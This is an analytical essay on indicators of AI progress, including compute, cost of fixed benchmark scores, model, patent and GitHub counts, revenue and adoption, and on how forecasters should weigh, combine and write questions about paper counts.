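Epoch AI's measure of capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved too. Forecasters who quote "growth in compute" should say which of the two they mean.

Much of this capacity doesn't go into research. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025, split almost evenly between research and running models for users. If a product's users double, the company may need many more chips even though its models haven't improved.

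Computing capacity is the hardest of these figures to fake. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, adding 1 percent to the world total would cost about $5 billion. Adding 1 percent to the AI Index's paper count would take about 2,600 papers, which would cost under $8 million at the paper-mill price of around $3,000 each. Announcing an investment costs much less than buying chips, and the amounts announced can be vague. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, the planned investment was anywhere from $100 billion to $500 billion. Forecasters should therefore count installed chips rather than planned spending.

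National totals are less reliable than the world total because smuggled chips may count towards the wrong country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Counting data centres instead doesn't solve the problem. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a count doesn't reflect their enormous differences in size. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

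### The cost of reaching a fixed score

Falling costs can reveal progress that a company keeps secret, because a better method often makes its products cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

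A cost that falls 13-fold a year falls about 47-fold (13^1.5) over 18 months. A job that cost $100 at the start would cost $2.13 at the end.

Individual results can be far from the average. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75 percent score on a PhD-level science test. The cost of achieving it fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall by only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, not better technology.

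The measured fall in price also depends on the test used. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold and cites another study that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

A job's cost depends on how many tokens the model uses and the price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that each scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath. The older one used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and the newer one used only 5 million that December. But the newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only to about a third.

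Even the size of the overall fall in prices is in dispute. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that prices per token, adjusted for capability, fell by only about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

| Estimate | Cost after 18 months of a job that cost $100 |
|---|---|
| Zhu's price index | $47 |
| *The Price of Progress* | $3.16 to $8.94 |
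| Roodman's average | $2.13 |
| The science test | $0.14 |

Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu compares 21,024 posted prices across the whole market, using a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. If one model stays at $10 and a rival with the same ability appears at $1, the lowest price falls by 90 percent, but the average falls by only 45 percent. Zhu's figure is more relevant to what a typical model costs for its ability, and Roodman's to how much ability a given price can now buy. Both use list prices, which leave out private discounts.

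Leaked test questions can distort the cost estimate more than the ranking of models. Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data. The ranking hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of the three methods Zhu tried. This illustrates Lewis's objection to capability scales, since scores can rank models correctly and still misstate the distances between them.

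A company could also make a fixed score cheaper for customers to reach by selling below cost. Nils H. Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Even without such pricing, the cost of a fixed score can keep falling after the best models stop improving, as developers find cheaper ways to do what their models could already do.

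### Why a count of notable models can fall

The number of notable models listed by the AI Index fell from 98 for 2024 to 95 for 2025, while the models improved. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Stanford HAI reports that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose by 30 percentage points within a year.

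The way Epoch AI builds the list explains part of this. Its staff choose models by hand, and a high citation rate is one way to qualify. Careful people could disagree about borderline models, and adding or removing a few would change the trend. The list also counts a breakthrough and a modest improvement equally.

Epoch AI also keeps adding models, including old ones. The AI Index used a copy of the list from February 12, 2026, which gave researchers only weeks to cite a model released in December 2025. If Epoch AI added four more models to 2025 and none to 2024, the decline would become a rise.

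The count of notable models also depends on company strategy. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models, and it could lower the total by releasing fewer, better ones. By contrast, a count with almost no entry requirement can grow very quickly. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the number of notable models fell from 119 to 95.

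### Patents

Patent offices around the world granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. Chinese patents made up 74.2 percent of them and American ones 12.1 percent. (Stanford HAI's text gives the American number as 15,290, but its chart and the percentage both imply about 15,900.)

A high patent count can reflect subsidies as well as inventions. For years, Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to file patents. If a patent costs $1,000 to obtain and brings a $1,500 subsidy, the applicant profits even if nobody ever uses the invention, and can profit more by splitting it into three applications. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to phase out these payments by 2025. Growth in Chinese patents may therefore slow around 2025 without any slowdown in research, a break in the data similar to those caused by arXiv's rule changes.

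The United States received 51.9 percent of the citations that later patents made to AI patents, and China received 29.8 percent. Nobody had cited 44 percent of Chinese patents, compared with 19 percent of American ones. This suggests that the average American patent has more influence, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The citation shares cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and the United States had a much larger share of grants in the earlier years, including 42.8 percent in 2015. Those patents have had longer to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, and citation customs differ between patent offices. American filings often cite Chinese patents, which suggests that Chinese patents have some value.

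Many AI patents describe ways of using AI, so counting them raises the same problem as counting applied papers. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. Stanford HAI describes a Chinese patent for using machine learning to divide computing resources among online services.

Patents are also slow. A patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing and may take years to grant it. Most AI patents then go another two or three years before their first citation. The 2026 AI Index has no patent data later than 2024. A patent can disclose work that never appeared in a paper, but a company that wants to keep a training method secret won't apply for one.

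### Downloads, repositories and stars

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Most were personal experiments that few people noticed. Only 206,880 projects, under 4 percent, had at least ten stars, which users give to publicly mark their interest in a project.

Stars are easy to fake because anyone can open an account and click. In 2024 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other institutions reported about 4.5 million suspected fake stars across GitHub, including on projects unrelated to AI. Users gave AI projects 18.2 million stars in 2025. Buying 200,000 more, ten each for 20,000 unnoticed projects, would raise that total by about 1 percent but would raise the stricter count, the number of projects above the threshold, by nearly 10 percent.

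The figures also probably understate China's share, because they leave out Gitee and GitCode, two Chinese alternatives to GitHub. Stanford HAI used to locate Chinese projects by internet address, but many users in China connect through VPNs, which disguise their location, so it now uses the location on a developer's profile. Combining figures from old and new editions could therefore show a shift between countries that never happened.

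A download count doesn't measure the number of users. One automated system that fetches a model every hour adds 8,760 downloads a year, the same number as 8,760 people who each download it once. The dataset Stanford HAI uses is filtered to reduce noise, but it covers only the 200 most popular models each week, which account for about half of the filtered downloads. Download counts also leave out most leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because the public can't download them.

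Audio models and models that classify or index text accounted for nearly 70 percent of the downloads in 2022 but less than 6 percent in 2025, when models that write text led. This shift is useful evidence of changing interests, but it doesn't show how much any of the models improved.

### Revenue and adoption

People are unlikely to keep paying for an AI system that does nothing for them, so revenue is evidence that a product is useful. By early 2026 OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $25 billion a year and Anthropic $19 billion. These annualised figures extend a short period's sales to a full year, so a company that sells $2 billion in its best month can report $24 billion even if it sells $18 billion that year. Stanford HAI took the figures from company statements and press reports, and describes them as "directional rather than precise".

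When prices fall, revenue can shrink even as use grows. If a company cuts its price by 90 percent and customers buy five times as much, its revenue halves. Revenue also excludes free use. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The estimated value to users rose 54 percent, from $112 billion a year in 2025 to $172 billion a year in early 2026. The number of users grew by 21 percent and the average value per user by about 28 percent, so a large part of the rise came from more people using AI. Some of the rest may come from people learning to use it better.

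Estimates of AI adoption can differ widely for the same country. One chapter of the AI Index gives a 53 percent adoption rate for generative AI, from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and a 28.3 percent rate for the United States, from Microsoft's international estimates. Using the survey figure for one year and Microsoft's figure for a later year would show a sharp fall in AI use even if use had not changed.

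Surveys of companies produce even higher numbers. In 2025, 88 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, but in almost every function, fewer than 10 percent said it was using AI agents at scale. The 88 percent figure counts a firm where one marketing team uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. The answers are also self-reported, and a manager who wants the company to look modern has a reason to say yes. The figure can also rise when a software supplier adds AI to a product the company already uses.

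AI adoption is a poor guide to which countries build the best systems. The United States produces more notable models than any other country, but Microsoft estimates that it ranks 24th in adoption, far behind Singapore, where the rate is 61 percent.

### Comparison with paper and citation counts

The table judges each measure by the same four criteria as the capability tests.

| Measure | Closeness to capability | Cost of faking it | Unpublished work it covers | Delay |
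|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper count | Poor, tracks research effort | Very low | None | Days on arXiv, months elsewhere |
| Citation count | Poor, tracks other authors' attention | Low for one person, higher for a country | None | Months to years |
| Training compute | Indirect | High to buy, low to misreport | Some, if outsiders can trace the chips | Weeks to months |
| World computing capacity | Indirect, and includes chips that serve users | Billions of dollars | Secret projects too, since they use the same chips | About a quarter |
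| Cost of a fixed score | Good for efficiency, not for the best performance | The losses from selling too cheaply, or less with leaked questions | Secret methods in products on sale | Days, once somebody tests the model |
| Notable models | Poor | Moderate, because people choose the models | Only models that outsiders know about | Months, with later revisions |
| Patents | Poor | Low where subsidies cover the cost | Inventions that their owners disclose | Years |
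| Downloads and stars | Poor | Very low | Almost none | Days |
| Revenue | Indirect | High for real sales, low for a flattering month | Secret methods in products on sale | Weeks to months |
| Adoption surveys | Poor | Low | Secret methods in products people use | Months |

These measures mostly fail for different reasons, so one scheme rarely distorts all of them. Paper mills don't increase the world's supply of chips, and patent subsidies don't raise AI companies' sales. LLMs are the main exception, because they make papers, code and patent applications easier to write. All three counts could rise together without any increase in research, so computing capacity is a better check on a paper count than the number of GitHub projects.

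## Using paper counts in a forecast

Forecasters can check a paper count against computing capacity, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the count. One argument in favour of paper counts is that crowds have sometimes predicted them very well. Metaculus (2019) had a median forecast of about 27,400 AI papers on arXiv in 2019, and 27,050 appeared. For July through September 2020, the Foretell crowd's mean forecast was 10,793 papers, and the actual count was 10,808.

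Foretell's next attempt went badly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) archive preserves the crowd's final odds for July through December 2021.

| AI papers on arXiv | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 26,000 (happened) | 1% |
| 26,000 to 28,000 | 9% |
| Over 28,000, up to 30,000 | 26% |
| Over 30,000, up to 32,000 | 34% |
| More than 32,000 | 29% |

Both Foretell questions used the same five arXiv labels, so a change of definition doesn't explain the miss. At the pace of summer 2020, about 21,600 papers would have appeared in six months. The range the crowd rated most likely was 39 to 48 percent higher.

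The two successes were also easier than they look. Metaculus took forecasts from August to October 2019, when more than half the year's papers were already online. Foretell's 2020 question stayed open until the day after the quarter ended, but its 2021 question closed on the first day of the period. In a review of 16 resolved questions, CSET worried that some forecasters had used data from the period they were forecasting, and decided to close later questions before the period began. But when CSET checked earlier forecasts on the questions most at risk of this, it found no material difference, so early closing may not be the main reason for the miss.

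Metaculus forecasters also expected too many papers in 2021. *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, by BellardiaLemonus, compares eight forecasts for narrower topics with the results, and the median forecast was too high in all eight. Some misses were tiny (747 papers forecast and 744 found), but the median for language processing was 9,600 and the result was about 8,000.

### Good forecasts of a poor measure

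Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters overestimated paper counts but underestimated progress on benchmarks. Anyone who took the low counts of 2021 as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been poorly prepared for ChatGPT a year later. Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark progress, though. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 they predicted a top score near 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was around 80.

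Even a perfect forecast of a paper count may reveal nothing about AI capability. Suppose one forecaster believes AI is advancing quickly and another believes it has stalled, but both expect 10,800 papers because they know the conference calendar. If that many appear, neither has a reason to change their mind. They can use the count to settle their disagreement only if they expected different numbers.

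Foretell's organisers wanted the count for another purpose, to help detect whether AI research was becoming less open. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes a future in which the economy is weak, tension with China is high and AI research has become less open, partly because defence grants restrict publication. Its warning sign for the loss of openness is the ratio of research activity to publications. If companies advertised more machine learning jobs while the number of papers stayed flat, researchers might be keeping more of their work secret. LLM-written papers make this sign less reliable too, because they can make a field look open while its leading laboratories publish less.

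The organisers cared most about surprises, which they measured as trend departure:

trend departure = (actual count − projected count) / width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

AI publications had a departure of −0.4, a moderate shortfall, exactly as the crowd had forecast. But one unusual year can make later surprises look smaller. In an example from Page and colleagues, trade between the United States and China was $109 billion below projection in 2019, a departure of 1.5. Including that year widened the interval from $71 billion to $156 billion, so a forecast for 2021 that was $142 billion below projection counted as a departure of only 0.9. A surge of fake papers in 2026 could likewise make a real change in 2027 look ordinary.

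### Questions still waiting for an answer

Five Metaculus questions about arXiv papers remain unresolved. Metaculus (2020) asked about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples, and Metaculus (2021) asked about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A second reinforcement learning question, from Metaculus (2020), runs longer, to 2031. The other two cover AI safety, interpretability and explainability (the study of how models reach their answers). The table compares the last estimates with the medians that BellardiaLemonus reported a few years earlier.

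| Topic | Count ends | Earlier median | Last estimate | Forecasting closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | December 31, 2026 | 6,600 | 7,121 | February 2025 |
| Few-shot learning | January 1, 2027 | 13,000 | Over 20,000 | February 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | January 1, 2027 | 36,000 | 35,600 | March 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | January 1, 2031 | 49,000 | Over 50,000 | February 2025 |
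| AI safety | February 14, 2031 | 12,000 | 14,500 | April 2025 |

All five closed long before arXiv's record months of 2026, so they show what forecasters expected in early 2025 and can't be updated for the surge or for arXiv's new monthly cap. If the results come in high, that will partly reflect events that happened after they closed.

Two of the questions also have ranges that are too narrow. Forecasters put 50.7 percent of their probability above the few-shot question's upper limit of 20,000, and Metaculus (2020) shows 54.5 percent above the 50,000 limit on the longer reinforcement learning question. The few-shot median is therefore known only to be over 20,000, which could mean 21,000 or 40,000.

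### How contamination weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and then the number of AI papers doubles. The new belief in fast progress is:

P(fast | doubling) = P(fast) × P(doubling | fast) / [P(fast) × P(doubling | fast) + P(slow) × P(doubling | slow)]

Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 50 percent chance, and then the paper count doubles. If fake papers and writing tools haven't inflated the count, a doubling might have a 0.6 chance under fast progress and a 0.3 chance under slow progress. The forecaster's belief in fast progress then rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67 percent. If fakes and writing tools make a doubling likely either way, with chances of 0.9 and 0.8, it rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53 percent. These probabilities are illustrative,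 and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Count | Chance of doubling if progress is fast | Chance if slow | Belief in fast progress after a doubling | Belief if it doesn't double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 36% |
| Contaminated | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 2 for the uncontaminated count and 1.125 for the contaminated one. About six independent doublings of the contaminated count would change the belief as much as one doubling of the uncontaminated count.

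The last column shows that a count's failure to double is still informative when almost everything pushes the count upwards. In this example, it is slightly more informative than with an uninflated count. This holds only if nothing else kept the count down. A submission cap or a stricter moderation rule could prevent a doubling whether progress was fast or slow, and then the failure would mean little.

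The surge in AI-written papers is partly a result of better AI, so the gap between the two chances may be wider than this. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.6, the belief would rise to 60 percent, which recovers some of the lost evidence.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the count is contaminated can average the two cases. If both are equally likely at any pace of progress, the chances of doubling are 0.75 and 0.55, and the belief rises to 58 percent. Checking a random sample of papers would show which case is closer to the truth.

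### Writing a question about a count

Vague forecasting questions are hard to resolve years later. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear who had won because the bettors hadn't defined "regularly" or "restaurant", so they needed an arbiter.

The term "AI paper" is also ambiguous, and counts depend on the database and search terms. BellardiaLemonus searched for the exact phrase "AI Safety" in work from 2000 onwards and found 67 results on arXiv, 55 in OpenAlex and 265 on Google Scholar. Metaculus' broader search for AI safety, interpretability or explainability found 560 arXiv papers in a single year. For artificial intelligence as a whole, Google Scholar returned about 605,000 results and arXiv about 50,500, so a forecaster who understood the field perfectly could still be wrong by a factor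 of about twelve by assuming the wrong database.

Consider a faulty question: "Will the number of AI papers on arXiv double by 2028?" The table lists what it leaves out.

| Missing detail | Possible dispute | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Double the 2025 total or the 2026 total? | Ask for a number |
| Categories | arXiv has a machine learning category in computer science and another in statistics | Give the category codes and say whether cross-lists count |
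| Date | A paper submitted in late December may carry a January number | Use the date of first submission |
| Database version | Authors and moderators change records later | Count from a copy saved on a stated day |
| Withdrawn papers | Some people would subtract them | Say that they count |
| Rule changes | arXiv may tighten or lift its cap | Say whether the count still stands |

A repaired version could read:

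> How many distinct papers first submitted to arXiv in 2027 (UTC) will carry any of the labels cs.AI, cs.CV, cs.CL, cs.LG and cs.RO, as a primary category or a cross-list? The count will come from the first complete copy of arXiv's metadata released on or after February 1, 2028. Each paper counts once, however many versions it has. Papers withdrawn after posting and papers that may be fake also count. The count stands if arXiv changes its submission cap or moderation rules. If arXiv splits or renames a category, its successors count. If arXiv releases no such copy by June 30, 2028, the question is canceled. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2026.

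If a question still resolves on the paper count after arXiv changes a rule, forecasters have to estimate the effect of likely changes. Almost any question covering 2026 would have been cancelled if a rule change were enough to end it.

The sentence about fakes is there because of a Metaculus policy. Unless a question's author says otherwise, moderators assume the question is about the true answer, not what a particular source reports. Without that sentence, someone could argue that the true number of papers excludes the fakes.

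Asking for the number of genuine papers would be better still, but resolving that question takes a lot of work. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* generally rule out questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Reading even a small sample of papers takes far longer, so the organiser would need an outside group to publish the estimate, with the sampling method and the rules for excluding papers fixed in advance.

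The same guidelines recommend closing a question just before a scheduled result, but CSET chose to close before the counted period begins. Closing late makes the final forecast more accurate but is a weaker test of foresight. An organiser can avoid this trade-off by keeping the question open but scoring a forecast saved before the period starts.

Prizes also give forecasters a reason to manipulate paper counts. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to forecasting questions, lists "non-incentive compatible questions" among common failures. On a topic with 250 papers a year, a forecaster who posted 25 more could raise the result by 10 percent. Broad counts are harder to manipulate, so prize questions should avoid very small topics.

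### Combining indicators that share errors

Adding more indicators helps less when the same thing can distort them all. Suppose papers, citations and GitHub projects each double, and each doubling is twice as likely under fast progress as under slow. If the doublings are independent, the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which raises a 50 percent belief in fast progress to 89 percent. If LLMs caused all three, the doublings count as one piece of evidence, and the belief should be no higher than 67 percent. An equally informative, independent rise in computing capacity would then raise it from 67 to 80 percent.

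For averages, the loss can be calculated from the correlation between the errors. If n indicators have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average is only as precise as this number of independent indicators:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three indicators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15 independent ones. The second and third add almost nothing.

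Forecasters rarely know the correlation between indicators, but they can group indicators by what could distort them. Suppose papers, citations and GitHub projects depart from their trends by 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, while capability tests depart by 0.1 and computing capacity by 0.2. A simple average of all five is 0.72. Combining the first three into one group, with an average of 1.1, and then averaging that with the other two gives 0.47. The simple average exaggerates the surge because it counts the effect of LLMs three times.

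Grouping can't correct an error that affects every member of a group, and choosing the weights still takes judgment. In Foretell's example, four signs of tension between the United States and China had an average departure of 0.6, but giving trade half the weight raised it to 0.8. Page and colleagues warned that combining such averages into a score for a whole scenario would magnify errors in choosing and weighting the metrics. A forecaster should therefore report each group's result beside the combined figure, because an average near zero can hide a positive result for publications and a negative one for capability tests.

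### When to drop the count

A forecaster should drop the paper count from a capability forecast when a large rise in papers would be about equally likely under fast and slow progress. To check, the forecaster can calculate the forecast with and without the count. If the count changes the probability by only 2 or 3 percentage points, as in the contaminated example, the uncertainty about the inputs is probably larger than that change.

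The forecaster should also drop the paper count if the corrected series can't show whether research sped up, or if it fails the test on held-back years. After a rule change such as arXiv's cap, the forecaster can set the count aside until the new series has a few years of data.

Before seeing the next result, the forecaster should write down what would make them drop the count. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss it as inflated by paper mills only when it contradicts their forecast. Even after dropping the count from a capability forecast, they can use it to predict how many papers arXiv's moderators will have to handle, since that number includes fakes.
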